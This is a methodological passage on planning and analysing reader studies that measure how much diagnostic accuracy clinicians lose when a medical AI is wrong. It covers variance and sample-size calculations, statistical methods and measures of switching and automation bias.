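A hospital that wants to know how much harm an AI's usual errors do needs to measure how much accuracy readers lose on real errors. Random errors are more informative about unusual failures, such as a software fault that makes the AI wrong on cases it normally gets right. Investigators can also randomize advice on cases the AI actually gets wrong, showing some readers its actual output, others a corrected version and others no output. Comparing the actual output with no output gives the loss on those cases, and comparing the corrected version with no output shows how much readers would gain if the AI got them right.

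## How many AI-incorrect cases and readers are needed

Ten readers who each interpret 12 AI-incorrect cases with and without the AI produce 120 pairs of readings. These provide much less information than 120 unrelated pairs would, because all ten readers see the same 12 errors. Most readers may follow the AI if it marks a scar that looks like a tumor, and nearly all may ignore it if it marks an obvious artefact. An eleventh reader would add information about the 12 errors but none about how misleading the AI's errors outside the study are. Readings by the same person are also related, since someone who trusts the AI on one case will probably trust it on the next.

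### The variance of the measured loss

For each reader and AI-incorrect case, count a change from right without AI to wrong with it as 1, a change from wrong to right as −1, and no change as 0. The loss is the average of these numbers. If every reader interprets every case in both conditions, the variance of that average (the square of its standard error) is approximately:

case variance ÷ cases + reader variance ÷ readers + residual variance ÷ (cases × readers)

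Here "cases" means AI-incorrect cases. The case variance measures how much the loss differs between cases, averaged over readers. The reader variance measures how much it differs between readers, averaged over cases. The residual variance covers everything else, such as one reader's unusual response to one case, or a reader's inconsistency when reading the same image twice. Adding readers shrinks the reader and residual terms but leaves the case term unchanged.

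Suppose the AI is wrong on 4 percent of a set of 300 cases, or 12 cases, and the accuracy loss varies among those cases with a standard deviation of 30 points. Even if there were enough readers to measure the loss on each case exactly, the standard error of the mean loss would be 30 ÷ √12, or 8.7 points. The 95 percent confidence interval would extend about 19 points in each direction. (The multiplier is 2.2 instead of the usual 1.96 because 12 cases give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.) A measured loss of 20 points could then reflect a true loss of anywhere from 1 to 39 points. Halving the interval's width would take about 41 AI-incorrect cases, or about 1,025 cases in total at the same error rate.

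The next table adds the other two terms, with invented standard deviations of 10 points for readers and 51 points for the residual.

| AI-incorrect cases | Readers | Pairs of readings | Standard error of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 120 | 10.3 points |
| 12 | 20 | 240 | 9.5 points |
| 12 | 100 | 1,200 | 8.8 points |
| 24 | 10 | 240 | 7.6 points |
| 41 | 10 | 410 | 6.2 points |
| 120 (12 different cases per reader) | 10 | 120 | 6.3 points |

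The 120 pairs in the top row give only as much precision as about 34 independent pairs, because 120 independent pairs would have a smaller standard error of 5.5 points. Doubling the cases to 24 reduces the standard error more than recruiting 90 more readers. The bottom row is a split-plot design in which no two readers share a case. It takes no more of the readers' time than the top row but needs ten times as many AI-incorrect cases.

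Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, derive a more general formula in which, again, only adding cases improves precision beyond a certain point. They apply it to a study in which five radiologists looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of MRI. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in the area under the ROC curve, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, such a study would need 213 cases with five readers and 134 with eight. With three readers it would need more than 2,000, because three people provide little information about how readers differ. By the same formula, even a study with an unlimited number of readers would need about 75 cases.

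Those totals are for a comparison that uses every case. If an AI were wrong on 4 percent of 213 cases, only eight or nine cases could be used to measure how much accuracy clinicians lose when it is wrong. A study with enough cases for its main result can therefore have far too few to measure that loss.

The number of cases needed also depends on how widely the results should apply. With five readers, Hillis and Schartz calculate that a study needs 213 cases to generalize to both other readers and other cases, 126 to generalize only to other cases, and 166 to generalize only to other readers. They recommend at least four readers for generalizing to other readers. A hospital testing its own three radiologists could reasonably limit its conclusions to those three, but a developer selling to many hospitals would need results that apply to other radiologists.

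### Choosing an analysis

The FDA recommends confidence intervals that account for variation among both readers and cases. Several methods can produce them, and the best choice depends mainly on the study design and the number of AI-incorrect cases.

Multi-reader multi-case analysis of variance suits a fully crossed study with at least four readers and a few dozen AI-incorrect cases. The most common version, the Obuchowski–Rockette method, calculates each reader's accuracy in each condition, then uses the cases to estimate how closely the readers' errors are related. To measure the loss, investigators run it on the AI-incorrect cases alone. The result is in percentage points, so it is easy to interpret. *Evaluating MRMC Studies with Binary Endpoints*, an overview by FDA researchers Song, Xu and Xiong, warns that the method can produce confidence intervals for sensitivity or specificity that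 extend below 0 or above 100 percent.

Mixed-effects logistic regression is more flexible. It can handle readers who interpret different cases, and it can include AI-correct and AI-incorrect cases in one model. It estimates the odds of a correct answer, with an effect for each reader and each case. Investigators often include effects that let some cases be harder than others but not effects that let the AI's advice be more misleading on some cases than on others. The model then assumes that every AI error does the same harm on the odds scale, which leaves out most of the case variance in the formula above and makes the interval too narrow. In *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, for example, the logistic model for overall accuracy allowed readers and cases to differ in accuracy but not in how they responded to the AI. (The main analysis there used the Obuchowski–Rockette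 method.)

A model that includes all these effects may fail to produce stable estimates with a dozen AI-incorrect cases. Converting its results to percentage points also takes care. Song and colleagues note that some investigators calculate accuracy for an average reader and an average case, which can differ greatly from accuracy averaged across all readers and cases. For example, if the typical reading has an 88 percent chance of being right, but readers and cases vary widely (a combined standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale), average accuracy is below 80 percent.

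Bayesian versions of these models help with small samples by combining the data with prior assumptions about plausible values. *Interpretable Bayesian Modeling for Multireader Multicase Studies* (Jacobs, Steffen and colleagues, 2026) presents two for studies with few readers, and notes that studies rarely have more than ten. One includes effects for individual cases, but it too assumes that the new technique affects every case equally on the odds scale, so investigators would have to extend it to measure the loss. When a study includes only a few AI errors, the estimate can also depend heavily on the prior assumptions, so investigators should show how it changes under different ones.

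Generalized estimating equations (GEE) estimate the average effect and calculate its uncertainty from the differences between clusters, which are groups of related readings. They suit studies with many clusters. Investigators choose what forms a cluster, and that choice determines which variation the confidence interval includes. *Comparison of Multimodal Large Language Models and Oral and Maxillofacial Radiologists* clustered readings by patient. That was reasonable for comparing two particular radiologists with three particular models, but it provides little evidence about other radiologists. When many readers share the same cases, investigators should use a version of GEE that clusters by both reader and case.

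Standard GEE intervals are too narrow when there are few clusters. In a simulation in *Variance Inference Beyond the Sandwich for Asymptotically Linear Estimators with Second-Order Remainders* (2026), intervals meant to contain the true value 95 percent of the time did so only 88 percent of the time with ten clusters. The jackknife, which repeats the calculation with one cluster left out each time, raised this to about 95 percent. *Optimal estimation of generalized causal effects in cluster-randomized trials with multiple outcomes* (2026) found a similar improvement with 30 clusters, from 85.0 to 95.2 percent. Both simulations had only one kind of cluster, so they don't show how well the jackknife would work when readings cluster by reader and by case.

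A bootstrap makes fewer assumptions. It repeatedly draws new samples of the study's readers and cases, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the loss each time. The spread of the results gives the interval. *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026) used this approach for 800 pairs of readings from 32 readers and 192 patients. It resampled readers and patients independently and kept each reader's aided and unaided answers on a patient together.

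The bootstrap also needs enough readers and cases to represent the wider population. With ten clusters in the first of those simulations, it did slightly worse than the standard method. It can also give false certainty, because if nobody changed an answer on any AI-incorrect case, every resample would show a loss of exactly zero. *Bootstrap Inference under General Two-way Clustering* (Hounyo and Lin, 2026) shows that estimates from data clustered in two ways are not always normally distributed, even in large samples, and proposes a bootstrap for linear regression that covers some of those situations.

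When there are very few AI-incorrect cases, exact tests are safer because they don't rely on large-sample approximations. Investigators calculate one loss per case, averaged over readers. If wrong advice had no effect, the aided and unaided answers would be interchangeable, so each case's loss could equally have had the opposite sign. Investigators therefore compute the average loss for every combination of signs and count how often it is at least as far from zero as the observed average. *FOCUS* (2026), a study of AI for brain and spinal cord pathology with six readers, used a similar test with 10,000 random rearrangements. Such a test varies the cases but not the readers, so its conclusions apply only to the readers who took part.

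The sign test also requires at least six AI-incorrect cases before any result can be statistically significant. With five cases there are 32 combinations of signs, so even if readers lost accuracy on all five, the two-sided p-value would be 2 ÷ 32, or 0.06.

An exact test doesn't help if the readings are not independent. McNemar's test compares the number of changes from right to wrong with the number from wrong to right, and Lee and Lee (2026) include it in *MRMCbinary*, a software package for reader studies. On the AI-incorrect cases in the PulmoFoundation trial, there were 12 changes from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The standard test gives p = 0.046 and the exact version gives p = 0.077. Neither is reliable, because both treat the 120 pairs as independent although they come from only about 15 cases.

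### Intervals that leave out the cases

Clustering by reader alone is a mistake when all readers interpret the same cases. An unusually misleading set of AI errors would then affect every reader, so comparing readers with one another wouldn't reveal it. The mistake is easy to make because clustering by reader seems to account for the repeated readings.

Guo and colleagues used generalized estimating equations (GEE) in the PulmoFoundation trial, clustering by pathologist within each of the four tasks. For the 99 frozen-section cases, AI multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.34 (95 percent confidence interval 2.11 to 2.61). For all 658 cases, where each pathologist-case pair was its own cluster, the odds ratio was 2.31 (2.13 to 2.51). With less than a sixth of the cases, the frozen-section interval should be more than twice as wide on the log scale. It is only 1.3 times as wide, probably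 because it reflects differences among eight pathologists and not among cases. The overall interval is also too narrow, because it is about as wide as it would be if the 5,264 pathologist-case pairs were unrelated. The improvement was large enough that AI almost certainly helped on average, but the same approach could make a small, uncertain loss look well established.

*Calibrating Reliance*, by Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, combines six experiments in which clinicians gave a diagnosis before and after seeing AI advice. Its variance estimate for accuracy adjusts for repeated answers by the same person but has no term for variation between cases. Its variance estimate for automation bias comes directly from counts of readings. In one experiment, seven orthopedic specialists read 12 spinal X-rays with a simulated AI that was 78 percent accurate. The AI was wrong on about three X-rays, which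 is too few to support any general conclusion about its errors, however many specialists read them.

### When the loss is not statistically significant

A study with 12 AI-incorrect cases and ten readers, as in the top row of the earlier table, would miss a true loss of 20 points more than half the time. If it found no significant loss, that would be weak evidence that wrong advice is harmless. The same is true of the Japanese trial of AI-generated diagnosis lists.

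Hillis and Schartz recommend reporting the confidence interval and comparing it with the smallest effect that would matter clinically. If a loss of 10 points would matter, an interval from −3 to 6 points rules it out, but one from −6 to 22 does not. Calculating the study's power afterwards adds nothing, because the interval already shows which losses the data can exclude. *Five Multimodal AI Configurations Versus Anaesthesiologists for Pecto-Intercostal Block Classification* follows this approach. It had only 29 negative cases, and one expert's specificity was 65.5 percent, with an interval from 47.3 to 80.1. The study uses the interval widths to describe its precision, not to show that small differences can be ruled out.

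Investigators who want to show that wrong advice does little harm should plan a noninferiority test. They choose the largest acceptable loss of accuracy in advance, then check whether the upper end of the confidence interval for the loss falls below it. A small study will usually fail this test, as it should, because it can't establish that the AI's errors are safe.

Small studies can also overestimate the loss. With a standard error of 10.3 points, a measured loss has to exceed about 20 points to be statistically significant. If the true loss is 10 points, any significant loss measured in a study of that size will be at least double the true loss. A review that included only significant results would therefore overstate the loss.

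### Testing whether the effect depends on the AI being right

Suppose a study estimates that AI raises accuracy by 10 points on AI-correct cases, with a standard error of 2, and lowers it by 12 points on AI-incorrect cases, with a standard error of 8. The loss is larger than the gain, but the gain is statistically significant (p < 0.001) and the loss is not (p = 0.13), only because there are fewer AI-incorrect cases. The non-significant result therefore doesn't show that the AI makes no difference when it is wrong.

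To find out whether the AI's effect depends on its being right, investigators should test the interaction between AI help and AI correctness. A logistic model for this has the form:

log-odds of a correct answer = *a* + *b* × aided + *c* × AI-incorrect + *d* × aided × AI-incorrect + reader and case effects

"Aided" is 1 for readings with AI and 0 for readings without it, and "AI-incorrect" is 1 for cases the AI gets wrong and 0 for cases it gets right. The coefficient *b* is the effect of AI on AI-correct cases, *b* + *d* is its effect on AI-incorrect cases, and *d* is the difference between them. Expressed in percentage points, *d* is the difference of differences described earlier, which here is 22 points. Its standard error is about 8.2 points if the two estimates are treated as independent, which gives p = 0.008. The data therefore show that readers respond differently to right and wrong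 advice, but the size of the loss remains uncertain.

Because a large gain alone could make the interaction significant, investigators should report the loss with its interval as well.

The same reasoning applies to comparisons between groups of readers. If junior readers lose 20 points (p = 0.01) and senior readers lose 14 (p = 0.08), each with a standard error of 8, the 6-point difference between them has a standard error of about 11, so it is no evidence that experience protects readers. The retinal triage study tested this kind of difference directly, using an interaction between workflow and disease.

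Investigators should also choose these groups before seeing the results. If wrong advice has no effect and they test ten independent subgroups at the usual 5 percent level, they have a 40 percent chance of at least one false finding. Splitting a dozen AI errors by lesion size, scanner or error type leaves a few cases in each group, so one unusual case can produce a striking result. The FDA says subgroups don't have to be large enough for significance tests unless the sponsor makes a specific claim about them. If the sponsor makes several such claims, the FDA asks it to specify in advance how it will correct for multiple tests.

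### Planning the study

Investigators should first choose the smallest loss in accuracy worth detecting, based on what the errors would do to patients. A loss of 5 percentage points might matter if the errors are missed cancers, while a larger loss might be tolerable if they lead only to an extra scan. The loss found in a pilot study is a poor target because a study designed to detect it may have too few cases or readers to detect a smaller loss that still matters.

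Researchers then need estimates of the three variances, preferably from an earlier study with similar readers and errors. Without one, they can estimate each standard deviation from a plausible range of true losses. About 95 percent of values fall within a range roughly four standard deviations wide, so if nearly all readers would have a true loss between 0 and 40 points, the reader standard deviation is about 10. The spread of case losses observed in an earlier study somewhat overestimates the true spread, because each case's loss is calculated from a limited number of readings and so includes chance variation.

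With these figures, investigators can calculate how many AI-incorrect cases they need for different numbers of readers. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a loss at the 5 percent significance level, they should aim for a standard error no larger than the loss divided by 2.8. The table uses the variances from the earlier example and a smallest important loss of 15 points.

| Readers | AI-incorrect cases needed | Total cases at a 4% AI error rate |
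|---|---|---|
| 5 | 164 | 4,100 |
| 10 | 63 | 1,575 |
| 20 | 44 | 1,100 |
| Unlimited | 32 | 800 |

The calculation assumes a fully crossed design and uses a normal approximation, so studies with few readers or cases would need somewhat more of both. The bottom row is the one to check first, because no number of readers is enough with fewer than 32 AI-incorrect cases. Investigators who can't obtain that many need to add AI errors by enrichment or fabrication. The FDA guidance advises against enriching a case set based on the AI's performance, so a company seeking clearance may need a separate study for this purpose, or should discuss the design with the agency first.

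Once the cases are available, the number of readers depends on cost. In this example, going from 5 readers to 10 reduces the number of AI-incorrect cases needed by 101, while going from 10 to 20 reduces it by only 19. If each reader can interpret only a limited number of cases, a split-plot design can include more AI errors by dividing the cases among the readers. *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026) used pilot data to plan such a study, with four readers each interpreting a different 160 of at least 640 cases.

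Sometimes the archive doesn't contain enough AI errors. With 20 AI-incorrect cases and ten readers, the example study could reliably detect only losses of about 23 points or more. Investigators can still run the study, but they should state that limit in the protocol and present the loss as an estimate with a wide interval. They should also publish the variance estimates, which Hillis and Schartz say researchers rarely do, so the next study can start from real figures.

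## Counting decisions changed for better and for worse

The loss on AI-incorrect cases is a net figure. If readers give up six right answers after seeing wrong advice but also correct one wrong answer, the net loss is five right answers. Counting the two kinds of change separately shows how often readers keep a right answer when the AI contradicts it, which the net figure can hide.

### The eight patterns

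In a sequential study, every reading has a first answer, an AI output and a final answer. Each can be right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. Cabitza and colleagues write them as three digits, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. In pattern 100, for example, the reader was right at first, the AI was wrong and the final answer was wrong. The invented counts below are for 200 readings of a yes-or-no diagnosis, with an AI that is right 80 percent of the time.

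| Pattern | First answer | AI output | Final answer | Readings | What the reader did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Right | Right | Right | 108 | Kept a right answer |
| 110 | Right | Right | Wrong | 2 | Harmful switch, away from correct advice |
| 011 | Wrong | Right | Right | 20 | Beneficial switch, toward correct advice |
| 010 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 30 | Kept an error despite correct advice |
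| 101 | Right | Wrong | Right | 14 | Kept a right answer despite wrong advice |
| 100 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Harmful switch, toward wrong advice |
| 001 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 1 | Beneficial switch, away from wrong advice |
| 000 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 19 | Kept an error that the AI shared |

Readers made 21 beneficial switches and 8 harmful ones, so the number of right answers rose from 130 to 143. Wrong advice can explain only six of the harmful switches, because the AI was right in the other two. Accuracy rose by (20 − 2) ÷ 160, or 11.25 percentage points, on cases where the AI was right, and fell by (6 − 1) ÷ 40, or 12.5 points, on cases where it was wrong.

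Researchers use conflicting names for these patterns. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found three naming schemes. Pattern 011 is "appropriate reliance" in one, "correct AI reliance" in another and "beneficial over-reliance" in the third. Under one scheme, pattern 000 also counts as over-reliance, even though the reader made the error before seeing the AI output. Investigators can avoid the confusion by publishing all eight counts.

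When a case has more than two possible diagnoses, a reader can also switch from one wrong answer to another. That reading still has pattern 000, so investigators should record whether the final answer matched the AI's.

### The measures and their formulas

Most published measures of switching are ratios of these counts. In the table, *n*₁₀₀ is the number of readings with pattern 100, and likewise for the other patterns. *N* is the total number of readings.

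| Measure | Formula | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | *n*₀₁₁ ÷ (*n*₀₁₁ + *n*₀₁₀) | 20 ÷ 50 = 40% |
| Relative self-reliance | *n*₁₀₁ ÷ (*n*₁₀₁ + *n*₁₀₀) | 14 ÷ 20 = 70% |
| Switch fraction | (*n*₀₁₁ + *n*₁₀₀) ÷ (*n*₀₁₁ + *n*₀₁₀ + *n*₁₀₁ + *n*₁₀₀) | 26 ÷ 70 = 37% |
| Negative consultation rate | *n*₁₀₀ ÷ *N* | 6 ÷ 200 = 3% |
| Automation bias, as log-odds | ln of [*n*₁₀₀ ÷ (*N* − *n*₁₀₀)] ÷ [*n*₁₀₁ ÷ (*N* − *n*₁₀₁)] | −0.89 |
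| Self-anchoring bias, as log-odds | ln of [*n*₀₁₀ ÷ (*N* − *n*₀₁₀)] ÷ [*n*₀₁₁ ÷ (*N* − *n*₀₁₁)] | 0.46 |

Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that readers corrected when the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that they kept when the AI was wrong. The remaining 30 percent is the share they gave up, the same measure as the 35 percent figure from the PulmoFoundation trial. It is related to the loss as follows:

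loss = *p* × (1 − relative self-reliance) − (1 − *p*) × *c*

Here *p* is unaided accuracy on the AI-incorrect cases, and *c* is the share of wrong first answers on those cases that readers corrected despite the wrong advice. In the example, the loss is 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125, or 12.5 points.

The switch fraction is the share of disagreements in which the reader adopted the AI's answer. It measures how much influence the AI has, but not whether that influence is good or bad. If readers had instead made 6 beneficial and 20 harmful switches in the same 70 disagreements, the switch fraction would still be 37 percent.

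The two log-odds measures come from Cabitza and colleagues. Automation bias compares the right answers readers gave up with those they kept when the AI was wrong. Self-anchoring bias compares the errors readers kept with those they corrected when the AI was right. Zero on either measure means an even split, not an absence of bias, so both are easy to misread. An automation bias of zero, for example, means that readers gave up half of their right answers when the AI contradicted them.

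In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues use the same two measures without the logarithm, which gives 0.41 and 1.59 in the example. They prefer the first to relative self-reliance partly because its formula includes all *N* readings, which they argue can make the estimate more precise. But only the 20 readings in which the reader was right and the AI was wrong show how readers respond to being wrongly contradicted. The standard error of the log-odds is 0.50 with all 200 readings in the formula and 0.49 when the log-odds are calculated from those 20 alone, as ln(6 ÷ 14). Relative self-reliance, reported with its raw counts, contains the same information and is easier to understand.

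### Dividing by all readings

Like the 0.2 percent figure from the PulmoFoundation trial, the negative consultation rate divides harmful switches toward the AI by every reading in the study. It is therefore the product of three quantities:

negative consultation rate = AI error rate × *p* × share of right answers given up

A rate of 7 percent could come from readers who give up a fifth of their right answers when the AI is wrong, if the AI is wrong on half of the cases and the readers are initially right on 70 percent of those. It could also come from readers who give up seven-eighths of their right answers, if the AI is wrong on a tenth of the cases and the readers are initially right on 80 percent of those.

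*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports this rate as its main measure of automation bias. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images of stained tissue. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with estimates from a real AI model. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 percent, the minimum needed for a common genetic test.

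In 67 of the 560 aided readings, experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold. Of these changes, 29 were beneficial and 38 were harmful, which gives a negative consultation rate of 7 percent (38 ÷ 560). Rosbach and colleagues note that an earlier review found rates of 6 to 11 percent in other specialties, and suggest that automation bias is fairly robust across settings. Similar rates are weak evidence of that, because the studies may have had very different AI error rates. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) had already reported the same 38 changes, so a review should count the experiment only once.

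Rosbach and colleagues do not report how many readings were at risk, meaning that the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong. They do state that the model was highly accurate on about half of the images. If the model was on the correct side of the threshold for those ten images, the AI was wrong in at most 280 readings, and experts gave up at least 38 ÷ 280, or 14 percent, of the right answers at risk. If it was on the wrong side for only five images, experts gave up at least 27 percent. Rosbach and colleagues published the participants' estimates, so other researchers can calculate the exact figure.

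Harmful switches toward the AI, which moved an estimate to the wrong side of the threshold, outnumbered beneficial ones by nine, so these changes left the experts with fewer correct classifications. The 7 percent rate does not show this net loss. Yet the experts' average error in estimating the percentage of tumor cells fell from about 14.4 to 12.0 points with the AI.

Counting switches does not show how large the errors were. Half of the readings had a ten-second time limit. There were 19 harmful switches with the limit and 19 without it, but the final estimates in those readings were off by an average of 27.8 points with the limit and 19.4 points without it.

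### Errors that readers keep

Cabitza and colleagues argue that ignoring correct AI advice is a bigger problem than automation bias. Their six pooled experiments involved more than 300 medical professionals and covered knee MRI, spinal X-rays, electrocardiograms and three endoscopy tasks. The AI was about 80 percent accurate in every setting except electrocardiograms, for which Campagner and colleagues report 70 percent.

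In the meta-analysis, accuracy rose by 3.5 points after participants saw the advice (95 percent confidence interval 1.9 to 5.1), although the paper's abstract gives the increase as 2 points. When the AI contradicted participants' first answers, they switched to the AI's answer 28 percent of the time and otherwise kept their own.

The 28 percent is a share of the cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Those cases made up only 27 percent of readings, so participants switched to the AI's answer in about 8 percent of all readings. Campagner and colleagues analyzed the same experiments and report a "deference strength" of 7 percent, which is a share of all readings. They add that other researchers call this measure the switch fraction, although their own definition of the switch fraction divides by disagreements only. The two papers cover largely the same clinicians,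 but a reader comparing 28 percent with 7 percent could conclude that one group was four times as easily swayed as the other.

In Cabitza and colleagues' pooled results, participants gave up roughly 14 to 18 percent of their right answers when the AI was wrong. The range reflects two different log-odds for automation bias, −1.83 in the paper's text and −1.50 in its table. Cabitza and colleagues call this bias negligible because its log-odds were well below zero, but a loss of that size matters if the answers concern fractures or bleeding. Participants also kept roughly two-thirds of their wrong answers when the AI was right, based on a pooled self-anchoring bias of 0.56 in the text and 0.70 in the table.

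These figures support the claim that ignoring correct advice was more common than following wrong advice. However, the pattern was reversed for spinal X-rays, and the confidence intervals for electrocardiograms and one of the endoscopy tasks include zero, so participants may have corrected as many errors as they kept. The sequential design may also have contributed to the overall pattern by making participants harder to sway.

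Overconfidence is another possible reason. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, gave 249 people logic questions with advice from an AI. Those who overestimated their own performance tended to rely on the AI too little.

A reader who keeps an error would have made it without the AI, so kept errors limit the gain but do not make patients worse off than before, whereas a harmful switch toward wrong advice is a new error. A hospital asking what harm the AI might introduce should therefore look at the 6 such switches in the invented example rather than the 30 kept errors.

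Cabitza and colleagues combine both problems in an "appropriate reliance" score. It counts patterns 011, 101 and 001 as successes, as well as 111 if the reader's confidence rose after the advice and 000 if it fell. The pooled score was 28 percent, which they rate as poor. But a reader who starts out right and fully confident, then agrees with a correct AI, counts as a failure because their confidence cannot rise. In the invented example, the score could range from 17.5 to 81 percent depending only on how confidence changed.

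Campagner and colleagues use the same formula but report an overall score of 51 percent. Their score for the electrocardiogram study is 52 percent, compared with 17 percent in the paper by Cabitza and colleagues. Until researchers explain that difference, the score is a poor basis for comparing AI systems.

### Correction and misleading rates

In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) used a different pair of rates to measure changes in diagnosis. They tested PULSE, a language model that searches the medical literature before giving a diagnosis. Five junior specialists diagnosed 82 difficult endocrinology cases, reviewed PULSE's output and then diagnosed the cases again.

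The five physicians corrected between 35.4 and 47.2 percent of their wrong first diagnoses (the correction rate). Huang and colleagues plot the share of right first diagnoses that each physician changed to wrong ones (the misleading rate) but do not state the values. They report that corrections outweighed harmful changes for all five.

The correction rate and the misleading rate have broader denominators than relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. In the study's chart, the correction rate is a share of all wrong first diagnoses and the misleading rate is a share of all right ones, whether or not PULSE was right. The study's text instead describes an analysis of cases in which the physician and PULSE initially disagreed. Using the chart's definitions, the correction rate in the invented example would be 21 of 70, or 30 percent, compared with a relative AI reliance of 40 percent.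 The misleading rate would be 8 of 130, or 6 percent, although readers gave up 30 percent of their right answers when the AI was wrong.

Based on the published percentages, PULSE's main diagnosis was wrong on 35 of the 82 cases. After seeing its output, each of the five specialists had the right main diagnosis on zero to three of those 35. The cases were hard, so the specialists may have been right on few of them even before seeing the output.

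Suppose one specialist had at first been right on five of the 35. The specialist kept at most three of those, and so would have given up at least two of the five right diagnoses that PULSE contradicted, or 40 percent. But the specialists were each right on about 28 cases at first, so two harmful changes would give a misleading rate of only 7 percent. A low misleading rate in this study would therefore not show that the specialists resisted wrong advice.

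### Changes that would have happened without AI

Some of the switches that studies attribute to AI probably reflect readers' ordinary inconsistency from one look to the next.

The spinal X-ray study gives a rough idea of how many changes would have happened without the AI's advice. The published percentages imply that the seven specialists changed about 20 of their 84 answers. They moved toward the AI's answer in about 16 of the roughly 36 readings where it differed from theirs, and away from it in about 4 of the roughly 48 where it matched. If people change 8 percent of their answers (4 of 48) regardless of advice, about 3 of the 16 switches toward the AI would have happened anyway. The true number may be higher, because agreement from the AI probably made the specialists less likely to reconsider.

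The problem is worse when the two answers come from separate sessions. Suppose a reader has a 60 percent chance of being right on an ambiguous case in each session, regardless of their previous answer. Even without AI, they would follow 40 percent of their right answers with a wrong one and 60 percent of their wrong answers with a right one. Each kind of change would occur in 24 percent of cases on average, so the two would cancel out and the average measured loss would be zero. Counting only harmful switches would instead attribute every change from right to wrong to the AI.

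This matters for the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which experts made their first estimates two weeks before their second. Their unaided estimates were off by about 14 points on average, so a second estimate for an image near the 25 percent threshold could easily fall on the other side by chance. Some of the 38 harmful switches and some of the 29 beneficial ones may have had nothing to do with the AI.

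The same concern applies to the experiment's evidence of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has seen. In a statistical model, the experts' final estimates depended on their own earlier estimates, with a weight of 0.55, and on the AI's estimates, with a weight of 0.44. But the experts and the AI based their estimates on the same cells, so part of the 0.44 may reflect agreement that would tend to occur even if the experts never saw the AI's estimates.

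To measure background switching, investigators need repeat readings without AI. If readers changed 10 percent of their first answers in those readings, in either direction, the invented example would look like this:

| | Changes observed | Expected without AI | Extra changes with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right first answers, AI wrong | 6 of 20 (30%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Wrong first answers, AI right | 20 of 50 (40%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |

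The repeat readings have to include cases that the AI gets wrong, because readers probably change their answers more often on hard cases. The rate at which readers abandon right answers when the AI is correct can't substitute for these readings. In the PulmoFoundation trial, pathologists changed only 20 of 4,347 right answers (0.5 percent) to wrong ones when the model's prediction was correct, but most of those cases were easier, and the correct prediction supported the answer the pathologists already had.

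### When readers give no first answer

Raees and Papangelis point out that a concurrent study cannot measure switching, because its readers record no first answer. Of the 22 studies they reviewed, 20 used a sequential design at least in part. If the readers in a concurrent study also interpret the same cases unaided in another session, investigators can pair the two answers and fill in the eight patterns, as in the PulmoFoundation trial. However, the counts will include background switching. If different people do the aided and unaided readings, investigators can measure only the net gain and loss.

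Asking readers for a first answer solves that problem but may change how they use the AI. He and colleagues describe earlier research in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to decide for themselves before seeing it. A sequential study could therefore understate how often clinicians follow wrong advice in clinics that show the AI's output from the start.

The PULSE study suggests the opposite. Another three junior specialists and three residents used PULSE while making their first diagnosis. They each correctly diagnosed between 3 and 14 of the cases that PULSE got wrong, compared with 0 to 3 for the specialists who had first diagnosed the cases alone. The groups were small and made up of different people, so the difference may have little to do with when they saw PULSE's output.

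Investigators can test the effect of giving a first answer by randomly assigning readers to answer before seeing the AI output or to see it immediately. If both groups have similar final accuracy on cases the AI gets wrong, the first group's switching rates are a reasonable guide to concurrent use. If their accuracy differs, the switching rates apply only to clinics where readers commit to an answer first, and the loss for concurrent use is the difference between the second group's final accuracy and the accuracy of unaided readings of the same cases.

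## False alarms and missed findings analysed separately

An AI can raise a false alarm about a healthy patient or miss disease in a sick one. A single figure for lost accuracy or a count of harmful switches combines the harm from both errors. The combined figure can be small even if readers dismiss nearly every false alarm and follow nearly every miss.

False alarms and missed findings also harm patients in different ways. *Navigating the Spectrum*, a study of AI for chest X-rays, notes that a false nodule can lead to a CT scan and unnecessary radiation, and that a wrongly diagnosed collapsed lung can, at worst, lead to a chest tube. A missed cancer may go untreated until it causes symptoms. A later section weighs these harms against each other, which requires measuring each kind of accuracy loss separately.

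### The two measures

Investigators can divide the AI-incorrect cases by whether the patient has the disease:

- On healthy cases that the AI flagged, the loss is unaided specificity minus aided specificity.
- On diseased cases that the AI missed, the loss is unaided sensitivity minus aided sensitivity.

They should divide the AI-correct cases in the same way, to check whether the AI made readers more reluctant to call anything abnormal.

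Some cases contain both errors, such as a mammogram on which the AI marks harmless tissue in one breast and misses a tumor in the other. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Zeng, Houssami and colleagues, 2024) calls this a location error. Only one of the seven mammography studies it reviewed reported any such errors.

Studies define missed findings and false alarms differently. Radiology Business' *Common features of breast cancers missed by AI* describes a study that counted a cancer as missed unless the software marked its precise location. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* scored readers per patient. A patient counted as a false positive if there was any false finding and as a false negative if any aneurysm was overlooked, so a reader who made both errors on one patient would meet both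 definitions.

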